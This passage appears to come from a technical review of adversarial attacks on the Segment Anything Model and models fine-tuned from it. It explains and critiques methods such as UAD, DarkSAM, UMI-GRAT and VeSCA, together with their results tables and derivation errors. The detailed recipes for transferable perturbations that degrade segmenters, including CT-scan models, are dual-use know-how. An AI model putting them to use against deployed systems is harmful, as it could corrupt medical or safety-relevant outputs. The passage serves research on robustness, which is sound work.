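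Lu and colleagues compared two older attacks on 100 images. Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (TAP) pushes an image's features away from those of the clean image, and the activation attack pulls them towards those of another photograph. Both attacks moved the features of the model they were computed on. On a second segmenter of similar design, TAP hardly moved the features, while the activation attack moved them about as much as on the first. Lu and colleagues suggest that a direction pointing away from the original can resemble noise, which another model has learned to ignore, whereas the features of a real photograph are meaningful to both models.

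A randomly chosen photograph may not be the best target, though, so they built one from the image itself. Their attack, Unsegment Anything by Simulating Deformation (UAD), has two stages. The first moves the pixels of the original image around and combines several distorted versions into a patchwork. An optimiser adjusts the distortion to meet three conditions:

- The outlines should differ as much as possible from those of the original.
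- Neighbouring pixels should move together, so that textures and object parts stay recognisable.
- A perturbation within the budget should be able to get close to the target's features. The optimiser checks this with a trial attack of four steps in each round.

The second stage perturbs the original image so that its features move toward those of the patchwork and away from their original values. The perturbed image still looks like the original, but the encoder's output resembles that of an image whose objects have different shapes.

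Lu and colleagues computed all perturbations on the ViT-B version of SAM with a budget of 8. They tested these perturbations on ViT-B, the larger versions of SAM, and FastSAM, a faster segmenter, using 1,000 images from SA-1B with 98,875 masks. The table gives the mean IoU between the predicted and annotated masks, so lower values mean more damage.

| Attack | What it optimises | ViT-B (surrogate) | ViT-L | ViT-H | FastSAM |
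|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack-SAM, many clicks | mask scores | 68.07 | 77.14 | 78.71 | 38.13 |
| TAP | features, away from the clean image | 63.49 | 75.12 | 77.36 | 37.67 |
| Activation attack | features, towards another photograph | 61.06 | 70.70 | 72.87 | 32.64 |
| UAD | features, towards a deformed image | 51.53 | 66.07 | 68.96 | 28.83 |

The activation attack beats TAP by 2.4 points on the surrogate and by 4.4 to 5.0 points on the other models, which fits the claim that a natural target helps transfer. UAD's lead over the activation attack shrinks from 9.5 points on the surrogate to about 4 on the others, so the deformation seems to make the attack stronger in general without improving transfer. The low scores for FastSAM are hard to interpret because the comparison has no scores for clean images, and FastSAM may do badly on these masks even without an attack.

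The same table shows the risk of comparing scores across studies. With a budget of 8, mean IoU was 63.49% after TAP but 7.33% after an attack with the similar objective of Croce and Hein. Croce and Hein attacked a different model, ran 100 steps instead of 40, and scored one click for each large object, whereas Lu and colleagues scored both clicks and boxes on about 100 masks per image.

Both groups that imitated a target image found that adding momentum, which had improved transfer between ImageNet classifiers, weakened their attacks. On ViT-L, the overlap with the target mask fell from 26.36% to 22.77% for the targeted attack of Zheng and colleagues, and the mean IoU left by UAD rose from 66.07% to 67.79%. Neither group tested momentum with the objective that only pushes features away.

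### One perturbation for every image

A universal perturbation saves the attacker from computing a new one for each image. The last column of Croce and Hein's table shows that the feature distance can produce one, but it needs a budget of about 4 to do serious damage. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SAM Meets UAP*, also used only the encoder, but they treated the perturbation as an image in its own right, optimising it so that its features stay almost the same when a photograph is added to it and differ from the features of ordinary photographs. If this works, the perturbation largely determines the features of any photograph it is added to. With a budget of 10, the mean IoU between SAM's masks before and after the attack was 15.01%, compared with 59.50% for a perturbation trained on SAM's masks for one image after another and 86.97% for random noise.

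Zhou, Song and colleagues (2024) went back to attacking the masks in *DarkSAM*. They call their method prompt-free, but its loss uses prompts and the decoder. For each training image, they prompt SAM at ten random places and merge the resulting masks into one outline of the main objects. The loss pushes scores below zero where SAM predicts an object and above zero where it predicts background. A second loss uses only the image. It keeps the coarse shapes close to the original and makes the fine texture as different as possible, because earlier research had found that SAM relies more on texture than on shape.

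Zhou and colleagues computed separate perturbations for clicks and for boxes, each with 100 training images and a budget of 10. On 2,000 test images from ADE20K, the perturbation for clicks reduced SAM's mean IoU under click prompts from 65.39% to 0.43%, and the one for boxes reduced it under box prompts from 74.59% to 4.87%. Universal attacks they adapted from older methods, including Attack-SAM, lowered the score for clicks by less than 5 points. The attack's strength depended on the training images. On the everyday photographs of MS-COCO, a perturbation trained on city streets reduced mean IoU to 22.23%, while one trained on MS-COCO itself reduced it to 1.16%.

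DarkSAM's effect also depended partly on the prompts used to compute its perturbations. When tested with boxes on ADE20K, perturbations computed with clicks lowered SAM's score by 47.00 points, against 69.72 points for those computed with boxes. Zhou and colleagues found good transfer from SAM to HQ-SAM and PerSAM, two variants that still segment whatever the user points at. A segmenter for CT scans, which has its own decoder and works on unfamiliar images, is much harder to attack. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026) have since attacked SAM 3 with universal perturbations under point, box and text prompts in *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation*.

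### Do full-model attacks overfit?

Attack-SAM, the feature attacks of Zheng, Croce and Lu, and DarkSAM showed how easily SAM itself fails, but none of these studies attacked a model fine-tuned for a new domain. Croce and Hein added a universal perturbation from SAM to images for SEEM, a promptable segmenter outside the SAM family with a different encoder, and its output stayed mostly stable. UAD did not transfer to SEEM either. Qin and colleagues write that the transfer of encoder-only attacks to downstream models had been "barely verified" before the work on universal starting perturbations.

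Their own experiments test both kinds of attack on fine-tuned models. On the shadow detector, Attack-SAM raised the balanced error rate from 1.01 to 1.43, and MI-FGSM on the encoder raised it to 3.01. On SAM-Road, recall fell from 67.9% to 47.1% under Attack-SAM and to 34.1% under the encoder attack. The encoder attack increased the shadow detector's error almost five times as much as Attack-SAM did, and reduced road recall 1.6 times as much.

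The shadow result is weak evidence, because all three scores are close to perfect on a scale where a useless detector scores 50. Chen and colleagues measured 1.43 for their detector without any attack, so the clean scores of the two studies differ by as much as Attack-SAM's effect. The road result is more informative, because SAM-Road uses no part of SAM's decoder, yet Attack-SAM still lowered its recall by about 21 points. A perturbation has to disturb the embedding to change SAM's masks, and some of this disturbance evidently carries over to the retrained encoder.

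An overfitted attack is strong on the surrogate and weak elsewhere. Attack-SAM fits this description across prompts, since it nearly erased the mask for the attacked click but left much more of the mask for other clicks. The term describes Attack-SAM less well across models. In tests by Lu and colleagues, the many-click version was 4.6 points weaker than TAP on the surrogate itself, but only 1.4 points weaker on ViT-H and 0.5 on FastSAM. Encoder attacks may therefore transfer better partly because they are stronger attacks overall.

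The optimiser may also contribute to the difference. The published version of Attack-SAM takes plain iterative steps, while MI-FGSM adds momentum, so the comparison by Qin and colleagues may not isolate the effect of attacking masks or features. A cleaner test would run both losses with the same optimiser, number of steps and perturbation budget, and match their strength on SAM before comparing them on the fine-tuned models.

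## UMI-GRAT: a universal starting perturbation and a gradient-robust loss

Croce and Hein's feature attack starts from a small random perturbation, and its loss uses only the encoder's final output. Xia and colleagues changed both to attack fine-tuned models. Their attack, UMI-GRAT (universal meta-initialized and gradient robust adversarial attack), starts from a perturbation learned in advance. Its loss also includes the disturbance in the encoder's intermediate layers, weighted by random noise.

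The attacker runs the first stage once, offline, using SAM and a collection of photographs. In the second stage, the attacker perturbs one image at a time, still using only SAM.

### Learning the starting perturbation

An attack with only ten steps depends a good deal on where it begins. Xia and colleagues set two goals for the starting perturbation δ. It should mislead SAM on most images without any further work, and a few more attack steps on a particular image should make it much stronger. If d(x, δ) is the feature distance that δ causes on image x, the attacker wants to maximise both

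$$\Pr_{x}\left[d(x,\delta)>\lambda\right]\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[d\left(x,\,U^t(\delta)\right)\right]$$

within the budget ε. Here λ is the distance at which an image counts as misled, and U^t(δ) is the perturbation after t further sign steps on that image.

The two goals can conflict. Suppose λ is 4. One perturbation causes a distance of 5, which five more steps raise only to 6, while another causes a distance of 3, which five more steps raise to 9. The first perturbation is better for the first goal, and the second is better for the second goal.

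Ideally, the second goal would measure the damage to the victim after a few steps computed on SAM. The attacker cannot measure that, so Xia and colleagues replace the victim with SAM and the victim's images with ordinary photographs. They assume, without testing this separately, that SAM roughly represents the average of the models fine-tuned from it. The first stage therefore does not measure transfer. It produces a universal perturbation for SAM that is also a good starting point for attacking SAM.

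To learn it, the attacker keeps two copies of the current perturbation, one for each goal. For the first goal, the attacker looks for the smallest additional change that pushes an image past the threshold λ. For the second, the attacker takes five sign steps that increase the feature distance. The two adapted copies, δ̃₁ and δ̃₂, then determine the new perturbation:

$$\delta_{\text{new}} = \delta + \eta\cdot\frac{1}{2}\left[(\tilde\delta_1-\delta)+(\tilde\delta_2-\delta)\right]$$

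This is the update rule of Reptile, a method for finding starting points from which a model can quickly learn a new task. If a pixel starts at 0 and its adapted values are 4 and 2, its new value is 0 + ½(4 + 2) = 3 with a step size η of 1, and 1.5 with η = 0.5. Xia and colleagues used η = 1, so the old value cancels out and the new perturbation is the average of the two copies.

They ran this procedure on the ViT-H encoder with 20,000 images, half from ImageNet and half from SA-1B, and repeated it seven times. The second goal alone requires 20,000 × 5 × 7 = 700,000 gradient computations. These would take more than six hours on one graphics card at the speed they measured for the much smaller ViT-B on half-size images, and ViT-H is slower. But the attacker runs the procedure only once and can reuse the result on any number of images.

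Xia and colleagues had a theoretical reason for choosing Reptile. Nichol, Achiam and Schulman (2018) showed in *On First-Order Meta-Learning Algorithms* that Reptile's update contains a term that increases the inner product between the gradients of different batches from the same task. Gradients with a positive inner product point in broadly the same direction, so a step that helps on one batch also helps on the other. Xia and colleagues say that their update moves toward agreement between the gradients of their two *goals*.

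The analysis does not support this, because the two goals play the role of two tasks and the term concerns only batches within one task. In the pseudocode, each copy is updated on one image after another, so the images are the batches. Reptile should then favour a perturbation at which the gradients from different images point in similar directions. This is useful for a universal perturbation, but only the averaging reconciles the two goals. The analysis also assumes a few small gradient steps, whereas the copy for the second goal takes 100,000 clipped sign steps in each pass, so the theory is at most a loose guide here.

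The perturbation is also learned on only one size of SAM, ViT-H. The two SAM-Adapter victims use ViT-H too, but SAMed, the CT-scan victim, uses ViT-B, so the attack on it starts from a perturbation learned on a different encoder.

### Perturbing one image

For each image, the attacker first adjusts the learned perturbation with one FGSM step of size 4. Xia and colleagues choose the step to bring the mean of the image's features closer to the mean feature of natural images, so that a CT slice or a shadow photograph looks more like the images SAM usually handles. If the learned value at a pixel is +8 and the adjustment is −4, the attack starts from +4. If the adjustment is +4, the sum is +12, which is clipped to +10.

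The printed algorithm has the wrong sign at this step. It adds 4 times the sign of the distance's gradient, which would increase the distance and make the image less like a natural photograph. The term should be subtracted to reduce the distance. This is probably a slip in the pseudocode, and readers can check it against the code Xia and colleagues published.

The attacker then takes ten steps of size 2. These can move a pixel's perturbation from +10 to −10, which is enough to erase the learned starting perturbation. The learned start can therefore help only by leading the search towards a different solution.

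The main change is the loss that these ten steps maximise. As in Proposition 1, the encoder is a chain of m modules. Let D_i be the difference between the output of module i for the perturbed image and its output for the clean image. The gradient-robust loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GR}=\left\lVert D_m+\frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\varepsilon_i\cdot D_i\right\rVert_p$$

where the ε_i are random noise that the attacker draws from a normal distribution at every step (they have nothing to do with the budget ε). Without the sum, this is the ordinary feature distance. The sum adds the disturbance at each earlier module with a random weight. The norm can be, for example, the sum of absolute values.

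Suppose an encoder has three modules and one feature, and the current perturbation changes the modules' outputs by 4, −2 and 6. The table shows two random draws, with the noise already divided by m − 1 = 2.

| | Module 1 | Module 2 | Module 3 (final) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference D | 4 | −2 | 6 | |
| Weights, first draw | 0.25 | −0.5 | 1 | \|1 + 1 + 6\| = 8 |
| Weights, second draw | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | \|−2 − 1 + 6\| = 3 |

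The final difference always has the same weight. The attacker can raise the loss by making the change at module 1 larger under the first draw and smaller under the second. The noise alters the gradient at every step, so the attacker cannot fit the perturbation to one exact path through SAM's layers.

The noise represents the attacker's uncertainty about how fine-tuning changed each layer. Xia and colleagues reason that a perturbation that still works when the gradient fluctuates should also work on a model whose fine-tuning the attacker hasn't seen.

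### From Proposition 1 to the loss

Proposition 1 attributes the gap between SAM's gradient and the victim's to an unknown gradient ∇hⁱ that fine-tuning adds to each module. Xia and colleagues simulate this term by multiplying SAM's own gradient by noise, which gives the noisy update in their Equation 16:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\prod_{i=1}^{m}\left(\nabla f^i+\varepsilon_i\cdot\nabla f^i\right)$$

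They then drop all terms that contain more than one noise factor and arrive at Equation 17:

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}\cdot\left(\prod_{i=1}^{m}\nabla f^i+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\varepsilon_i\cdot\prod_{j=1}^{i-1}\nabla f^j\right)$$

The second formula, as printed, does not follow from the first. Expanding the product gives, for each module i, a term in which ε_i multiplies the gradients of all m modules, but in the printed formula ε_i multiplies only the gradients of the modules before i.

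The example of two modules with gradients 2 and 3 shows the difference. Let the noise be 0.1 for the first module and −0.2 for the second, and let the loss gradient be 1:

| Formula | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 2 × 3 | 6.00 |
| Full noisy product (Equation 16) | 2.2 × 2.4 | 5.28 |
| Correct simplification | 6 + 0.1 × 6 − 0.2 × 6 | 5.40 |
| Printed simplification (Equation 17) | 6 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 | 5.70 |

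The correct simplification is off by 0.12, the value of the one term with two noise factors. The printed simplification is off by 0.42. It omits much more in a deep encoder, because for the first of ViT-B's 12 layers it drops the gradients of all 12 layers.

The printed formula makes more sense if the noise is read differently. Suppose the attacker treats the whole route from module i to the output as unknown and represents it with a random matrix, so the missing gradients become part of the noise. This matches the loss fairly well, because the loss maps the disturbance at module i to the output with random weights, skipping the modules in between. But this is a stronger assumption than the one Xia and colleagues state. SAMed and SAM-Adapter keep Meta's original weights in every layer, so the attacker knows a great deal about the later modules.

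Two further details suggest that the loss is a heuristic inspired by the proposition, not derived from it. First, the factor 1/(m − 1) appears in the loss but in neither formula above. Second, Xia and colleagues give the noise the same dimensions as ∇hⁱ, which is far too large to sample. For a full-size image, a layer of ViT-B outputs 4,096 patches with 768 features each, about 3.1 million numbers, so the gradient of its output with respect to its input has about ten trillion entries. The noise the attack actually uses must be much smaller.

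With one random number per layer, the simplest choice, Equation 16 would multiply the entire gradient by a single factor. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign would not change unless that factor were negative. The same choice does have an effect in the loss, as the three-module example shows, so the loss behaves differently from the formula it is supposed to come from.

### Noise as a model of fine-tuning

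The noise is isotropic, with the same strength in every direction and no correlation between its entries. SAMed's rank-4 LoRA updates, by contrast, affect only four of a matrix's 768 input directions. An isotropic random matrix of the same size has only about 0.5% of its strength, measured by squared entries, in those four directions.

If the rank-4 correction and the random matrix have the same overall size (the square root of the sum of their squared entries), the correction is at least seven times as strong in its strongest direction as the random matrix is in its own. A perturbation could therefore withstand a lot of isotropic noise and still fail if LoRA happened to alter a direction that the perturbation depends on.

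Isotropic noise still has some justification, because the attacker doesn't know which four directions a developer's training will change. Averaged over all the possible choices, random low-rank updates have no preferred direction, so isotropic noise has the right average behaviour even though no single draw resembles a LoRA update. The low rank also applies to the updates of the query and value matrices, not to the gradient of a whole transformer layer. Changing the queries changes how much each patch draws on the others, which affects the layer's gradient in many more directions.

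The noise represents SAM-Adapter less well because the adapters add a second route from the pixels into each layer, and the noise is only on the existing route. The attacker also draws new noise at each of the ten steps, while the change made by fine-tuning stays fixed.

A simple calculation shows another way in which the loss may work. Suppose that the noise has mean zero and variance σ², that its entries are independent, with one for each feature value, and that the norm is the squared ℓ2 norm. Averaged over the noise, the loss is

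$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{L}_{GR}\right]=\lVert D_m\rVert^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{(m-1)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{m-1}\lVert D_i\rVert^2$$

The random signs cancel on average, leaving the ordinary feature distance plus a term that rewards disturbing every earlier layer. In the three-module example with σ = 1, the average is 36 + ¼(16 + 4) = 41. Attacking all layers at once could help transfer even without simulating fine-tuning, because the errors in Proposition 1 build up from layer to layer, so the victim's early layers should still respond much as SAM's do.

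The size of this bonus depends on σ, but Xia and colleagues don't give its value. If σ were 1 and the differences were equally large in all 12 layers of ViT-B, the 11 earlier layers together would add 11/11² = 1/11, or about 9%, to the loss. It would be surprising if such a small term produced a large gain, so either the noise is stronger, the earlier layers' differences are larger, or the random fluctuation itself matters.

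Results on SAM 3 also suggest that the loss is useful even when the attacker has the victim's own weights and no unknown fine-tuning to simulate. *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation* (Wang, Zhang and Yang, 2026) adapted six older attacks to compute one universal perturbation with full access to SAM 3. The strongest was the one taken from Xia and colleagues, which the paper calls GRAT. It cut SAM 3's average precision, a score that rewards finding the right objects with accurate masks, from 59.43 to 21.76, while the next best attack cut it to 47.54. The paper did not test GRAT without its noisy terms, so it is unclear which part of the attack was responsible.

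### The ablation

To measure how much each part contributes, Xia and colleagues ran an ablation that added the learned start and the robust loss, separately and together, to two existing attacks, MI-FGSM and PGN. PGN averages gradients from several nearby points to look for a broad, flat peak of the loss. The table gives the Dice score of SAMed on CT scans, the balanced error rate of the shadow detector, and the structure measure and mean absolute error of the camouflage detector on COD10K.

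| Attack | CT Dice | Shadow error | Camouflage structure | Camouflage MAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 81.88 | 1.43 | 0.883 | 0.025 |
| MI-FGSM | 40.83 | 4.31 | 0.372 | 0.214 |
| MI-FGSM + learned start | 37.54 | 4.72 | 0.361 | 0.247 |
| MI-FGSM + robust loss | 6.34 | 8.07 | 0.369 | 0.218 |
| MI-FGSM + both (UMI-GRAT) | 5.22 | 12.46 | 0.360 | 0.248 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 5.16 | 0.368 | 0.230 |
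| PGN + learned start | 41.13 | 6.46 | 0.352 | 0.277 |
| PGN + robust loss | 15.51 | 10.36 | 0.363 | 0.241 |
| PGN + both | 9.62 | 33.98 | 0.358 | 0.262 |

On CT scans, the robust loss accounts for almost all of the improvement over MI-FGSM, which alone leaves a Dice score of 40.8. Adding the robust loss lowers the score to 6.3, while adding the learned start lowers it only to 37.5. Using both lowers it about one point further than the loss alone. The learned start may help so little partly because it comes from ViT-H.

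On shadows, the two parts reinforce each other. The start alone raises the error by 0.4 and the loss alone raises it by 3.8, but together they raise it by 8.2. The combined effect is much larger with PGN. Xia and colleagues do not explain this interaction. The plain feature distance may quickly lead the search away from the learned start, while the noisy loss may let it stay nearby, but nobody has measured how much of the start remains after the ten steps.

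On camouflage images the pattern is reversed. MI-FGSM is already strong there, the loss adds very little, and the start accounts for nearly all of the small improvement. With PGN, the start alone does slightly more damage than the start and the loss together. Xia and colleagues see this as confirmation of their theory that the loss should help most when the victim has moved far from SAM, and the start when the victim has kept much of it. Their numbers fit the claim about the loss well. The claim about the start is less convincing, because the start contributes most when it is combined with the robust loss on shadow images, where the victim differs greatly from SAM.

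The main effects are much larger than the variation between random seeds. In a separate test on a subset of the images, Xia and colleagues repeated each attack with five seeds. On CT scans, MI-FGSM reduced the Dice score to 31.35 (standard deviation 1.11), and UMI-GRAT reduced it to 2.01 (standard deviation 0.28). The effect of the learned starting perturbation alone is harder to separate from chance, because it raised the shadow error by only 0.41, while the standard deviation of MI-FGSM's shadow error across seeds was 0.26.

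The same test casts doubt on the most striking number in the table, the shadow error of 33.98 that PGN with both additions caused on the full set. That is about two thirds of the error of a useless detector. On the subset, the average was 16.41 with a standard deviation of 0.79. UMI-GRAT was much more consistent, with 12.46 on the full set and 10.10 on the subset. PGN's high error evidently depends on which images the evaluator chose.

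Qin and colleagues independently ran UMI-GRAT against the same type of shadow detector and measured an error of 11.96, close to the original 12.46.

Despite the errors in the derivation, the ablation shows that adding the noisy intermediate terms makes perturbations from SAM far more damaging to SAMed and the shadow detector. The ablation does not show that the noise works by simulating fine-tuning, because Xia and colleagues did not test any alternatives to it. They could have tried low-rank noise that resembles LoRA, or fixed positive weights for the intermediate layers, which would still reward disturbing those layers but without randomness. If fixed weights worked as well on SAMed, the explanation based on gradient deviation would be unnecessary, whereas better results from low-rank noise would be good evidence for it.

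ILPD, which also attacks intermediate layers, left SAMed with a Dice score of 33.65, far above the 6.34 left by the robust loss alone. Attacking intermediate layers is therefore not enough in itself, at least in the way that ILPD does it. The comparison is only partial because ILPD differs from the robust loss in more than the noise. It first computes a direction in which to push an intermediate layer's features and then follows it.

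The ablation also leaves out the single step that moves an image's mean feature towards that of natural images, which may matter more than its small place in the algorithm suggests. Qin and colleagues compared two starts for their own attack on the shadow detector. The detector's error was 10.76 with the universal perturbation of Xia and colleagues, and 11.52 with a short preliminary attack that pulls each image's features towards the average of 40 images from SA-1B. The method that needs 40 reference images did at least as well as the one that needs 20,000. The comparison covers only one victim model and a different attack, but it suggests that much of the benefit of the learned start comes from moving the features of unfamiliar images closer to those of SAM's training images, which an attacker can do for each image with little computation.

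### Combining UMI-GRAT with other attacks

Xia and colleagues present UMI-GRAT as an addition to other transfer attacks and tested it with four of them. DMI-FGSM randomly resizes and pads the image at each step. BSR cuts the image into blocks, then shuffles and rotates them. PGN and ILPD are described above.

| Other attack | CT Dice, alone | CT Dice, with UMI-GRAT | Shadow error, alone | Shadow error, with UMI-GRAT |
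|---|---|---|---|---|
| (UMI-GRAT only) | | 5.22 | | 12.46 |
| DMI-FGSM | 34.51 | 5.28 | 4.39 | 5.48 |
| PGN | 43.15 | 9.62 | 5.16 | 33.98 |
| BSR | 25.70 | 3.61 | 5.20 | 7.00 |
| ILPD | 33.65 | 3.52 | 4.40 | 15.56 |

Xia and colleagues stress that every attack in the table does more damage with UMI-GRAT than without it. Compared with the first row, which is the relevant baseline for an attacker who already has UMI-GRAT, the combinations give mixed results. Adding DMI-FGSM or BSR roughly halves the shadow error, possibly because both attacks move the image's content around at each step, which interferes with the fixed pattern of the learned start. Adding PGN strengthens the attack on shadows, though much less on the subset, and weakens it on CT scans.

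Only ILPD improves on UMI-GRAT on every measure that Xia and colleagues report for the three tasks. The gains are small on camouflage images and larger elsewhere. This fits their argument that the two methods solve different problems, with ILPD choosing the direction to push the features and the robust loss making the push less sensitive to SAM's exact gradient.

On CAMO, one of the three camouflage datasets, adding UMI-GRAT weakened all four attacks by the structure measure. With ILPD, for example, the score rose from 0.310 to 0.321. By mean absolute error, PGN and ILPD became slightly weaker and the other two became stronger. Xia and colleagues fairly describe this as a slight drop, but it means that UMI-GRAT does not always help when the victim's images already resemble SAM's.

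### Cost and stated limitations

Apart from its offline stage, UMI-GRAT takes only slightly longer than MI-FGSM. Xia and colleagues measured 0.36 seconds per image for UMI-GRAT and 0.32 for MI-FGSM on 512 × 512 images, using the ViT-B encoder and one RTX 4090 graphics card. The preliminary adjustment requires one gradient beyond the usual ten, which would account for most of the difference. Using the intermediate outputs adds almost no time because the encoder computes them anyway.

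The other attacks are slower. ILPD took 0.66 seconds and DMI-FGSM 0.69. BSR took 2.91 seconds and PGN 3.96, because both process eight versions of the image at each step. Qin and colleagues measured a somewhat larger gap between MI-FGSM and UMI-GRAT, at 0.37 and 0.48 seconds. They note that the UMI-GRAT figure excludes the time spent learning the universal perturbation.

Xia and colleagues state two limitations. They tested UMI-GRAT only on SAM and models fine-tuned from it, so its effect on other large public models is unknown, although nothing in the method depends on SAM's architecture. They also propose no defence for developers who fine-tune SAM.

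## VeSCA: searching for a region of perturbations instead of a single one

UMI-GRAT produces one perturbation for each image. VeSCA (Vertex-Refining Simplicial Complex Attack), by Qin and colleagues, builds a region of perturbations that disturb SAM's encoder and draws one at random. The attack requires SAM's image encoder, the victim's image and 40 images from SA-1B.

### Why a region might transfer better than a point

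The reasoning behind VeSCA goes back to *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017), which studies how many independent, meaning perpendicular, perturbations can fool a classifier on a given image. Near the image, the loss rises fastest along its gradient, and a perturbation at an angle to the gradient achieves only a fraction α of that rise. The paper proves that at most 1/α² perpendicular perturbations of the same size can each achieve this fraction, so if a fifth of the maximum rise is enough to fool the model, there are up to 25 such perturbations.

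Tramèr and colleagues then tested two small networks that recognise handwritten digits. On average, 44 perpendicular perturbations fooled the network used to compute them, and 25 of these also fooled the other network. Random points in the space that the perturbations span fooled the first network in 99% of cases and the other in 89%. They concluded that each model has a large connected region of harmful perturbations and that attacks transfer where two such regions overlap. Regions with more dimensions are more likely to overlap.

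A one-dimensional example shows why the size of the region matters. Suppose that along some line, SAM fails for perturbations between 2 and 4 and between 6 and 14, and that fine-tuning moves the ends of these ranges by up to 3. A perturbation of 3 may no longer work on the fine-tuned model, but a perturbation of 10 still does. The attacker submits only one image, and finding a wide region helps them choose a perturbation far from its edges.

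The evidence was weaker for convolutional networks, then the standard image classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues found 15 perpendicular perturbations on one such network, of which only about two transferred to another. Random points from the region fooled the second network in 63% of cases, compared with 68% for a single gradient step, so the region had no clear advantage. They also built a version of the digit dataset on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic model.

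Overlap is only one of several explanations for transfer. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024) also lists the ideas that different models learn similar features, weights or decision boundaries. According to *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025), finding all the regions in which two models overlap may be infeasible. An attacker who has only SAM also cannot observe the victim's region. VeSCA maps a small part of SAM's region and relies on the victim sharing it.

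### Simplices and complexes

A simplex is the shape that fills the space between a few corner points, called vertices. Two vertices give a line segment, three give a triangle and four give a tetrahedron, a pyramid with a triangular base. A simplicial complex is a collection of simplices that may share vertices, edges or faces. Qin and colleagues use four tetrahedra for each image.

The vertices here are images. An image of 1024 × 1024 pixels with three colour values each is a list of about 3.1 million numbers, so it is a point in a space with that many dimensions. Every point in the simplex is a weighted average of its M vertices:

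$$S=\left\{\sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\omega_m x_m \;:\; \omega_m\ge 0,\ \sum_{m=0}^{M-1}\omega_m=1\right\}$$

If every vertex is within the budget ε of the clean image, so is every point in the simplex, because each point is a weighted average of the vertices. An attack can therefore use four images to define infinitely many permitted perturbations.

However, averaging also weakens perturbations. If the four vertices change a colour value by +10, +10, −10 and +2, the centre of the tetrahedron changes it by only +3. The more the vertices differ, the larger the region, but the less of the budget its interior points use. A tetrahedron also extends in only three of the space's 3.1 million dimensions.

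Qin and colleagues adapted the method from *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (Benton, Maddox and colleagues, 2021), which searches for simplices of network weights with low loss. Every set of weights in these simplices classifies well, and Benton and colleagues improved accuracy by averaging the predictions of many networks drawn from them. Qin and colleagues instead keep the weights fixed and vary the image to find a high loss. They write that their ensemble of simplices approximates the same kind of averaging, and that this guarantees a gain in performance. But an attacker who submits one image gets only one prediction from the victim, so there are no other predictions to average it with.

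### The first vertex

VeSCA starts from the clean image and takes ten MI-FGSM steps of size 1 to find the first vertex. The loss combines a push away from the clean image's features with a pull towards the features of ordinary photographs:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\phi(x)\rVert_1-\lVert\phi(x+\delta)-\bar\phi\rVert_1$$

Here φ is SAM's image encoder, and φ̄ is its average output over 40 random images from SA-1B. Qin and colleagues call the pull "domain re-adaptation". It is meant to reduce the mismatch between SAM's features and the victim model's, which they attribute to the different training data.

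The ℓ1 distance adds up the differences in the individual features, so the effect of the loss is visible in a single feature. Suppose that its value is 2 for the clean image and 5 on average for the SA-1B images:

| Value for the perturbed image | Distance from clean value | Distance from SA-1B average | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | −3 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
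| 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

The loss rises only while the feature moves from its clean value to the SA-1B average, and is flat on both sides. The push therefore doubles the pull between these two values and cancels it everywhere else, without adding a direction of its own. In effect, the first vertex comes from a targeted attack whose target is the average SA-1B photograph. The activation attack in the tests of Lu and colleagues, which transferred comparatively well, also targets a photograph.

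Unlike the attack of Croce and Hein, VeSCA needs no random start, because the pull gives a direction even at the clean image.

UMI-GRAT has a similar but weaker pull, because it moves the features towards those of natural images only in one preliminary step, not in the ten steps that follow.

### Growing the simplices

To start the other three tetrahedra, VeSCA makes three altered copies of the first vertex. It cuts the image into a 64 × 64 grid of patches, rotates each patch by a random angle, resizes it to fit and shuffles the patches. At SAM's input size, each patch is 16 × 16 pixels, the same size as in SAM's encoder. Qin and colleagues designed this step to disrupt attention between patches.

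Each tetrahedron then gains three more vertices, one at a time. The new vertex starts at the centre of the existing ones, which stay fixed. In each of ten steps, the attacker draws H random points from the simplex that the new vertex forms with the old ones, and moves the new vertex to increase

$$\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\lVert\phi(x_h)-\phi(x)\rVert_1+\lambda\log V(S)$$

where x_h are the random points and V(S) is the volume of the simplex. The average makes the attacker look for a vertex whose mixtures with the others also disturb the encoder. Without the volume term, the new vertex could stay close to the old ones, and the region would shrink towards a point. The pull towards SA-1B does not appear in this loss, so it affects the later vertices only through their starting positions.

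The volume comes from the distances between the vertices. If d_ij is the distance between vertices i and j, the Cayley–Menger determinant CM is the determinant of the table of squared distances, with an added row and column of ones and a zero in the corner. The volume follows from

$$V^2=\frac{(-1)^M}{\left((M-1)!\right)^2\,2^{M-1}}\;CM$$

For a triangle with sides 3, 4 and 5, the squared distances are 9, 16 and 25:

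$$CM=\begin{vmatrix}0&9&16&1\\9&0&25&1\\16&25&0&1\\1&1&1&0\end{vmatrix}=9^2+16^2+25^2-2(9\cdot16+16\cdot25+9\cdot25)=-576$$

With M = 3, the factor in front is −1/(4 × 4) = −1/16, so V² = 36 and V = 6, which is the triangle's area, half of 3 × 4. The six distances between a tetrahedron's four vertices are enough to compute its volume, so the attacker never has to work with 3.1 million dimensions.

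The weight λ is 0.1 divided by the logarithm of the existing simplex's volume, which keeps the volume term from growing too large as vertices are added. If the existing simplex is the side of length 3, λ is 0.1/log 3, or 0.091. Moving the third vertex twice as far away doubles the triangle's area from 6 to 12 and raises the loss by 0.091 × log 2, or 0.063. Because the volume term is logarithmic, doubling the area at this λ adds the same amount whatever the triangle's size.

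The volume formula also works for two vertices, where it gives the distance between them. Qin and colleagues leave the volume term out when they add the second vertex because they say a volume needs at least three, but their pseudocode uses the volume of a two-vertex simplex to compute λ for the third. The third vertex starts at the midpoint of the first two, where the triangle has no area and the logarithm is undefined, so a working implementation must move it slightly before the first step.

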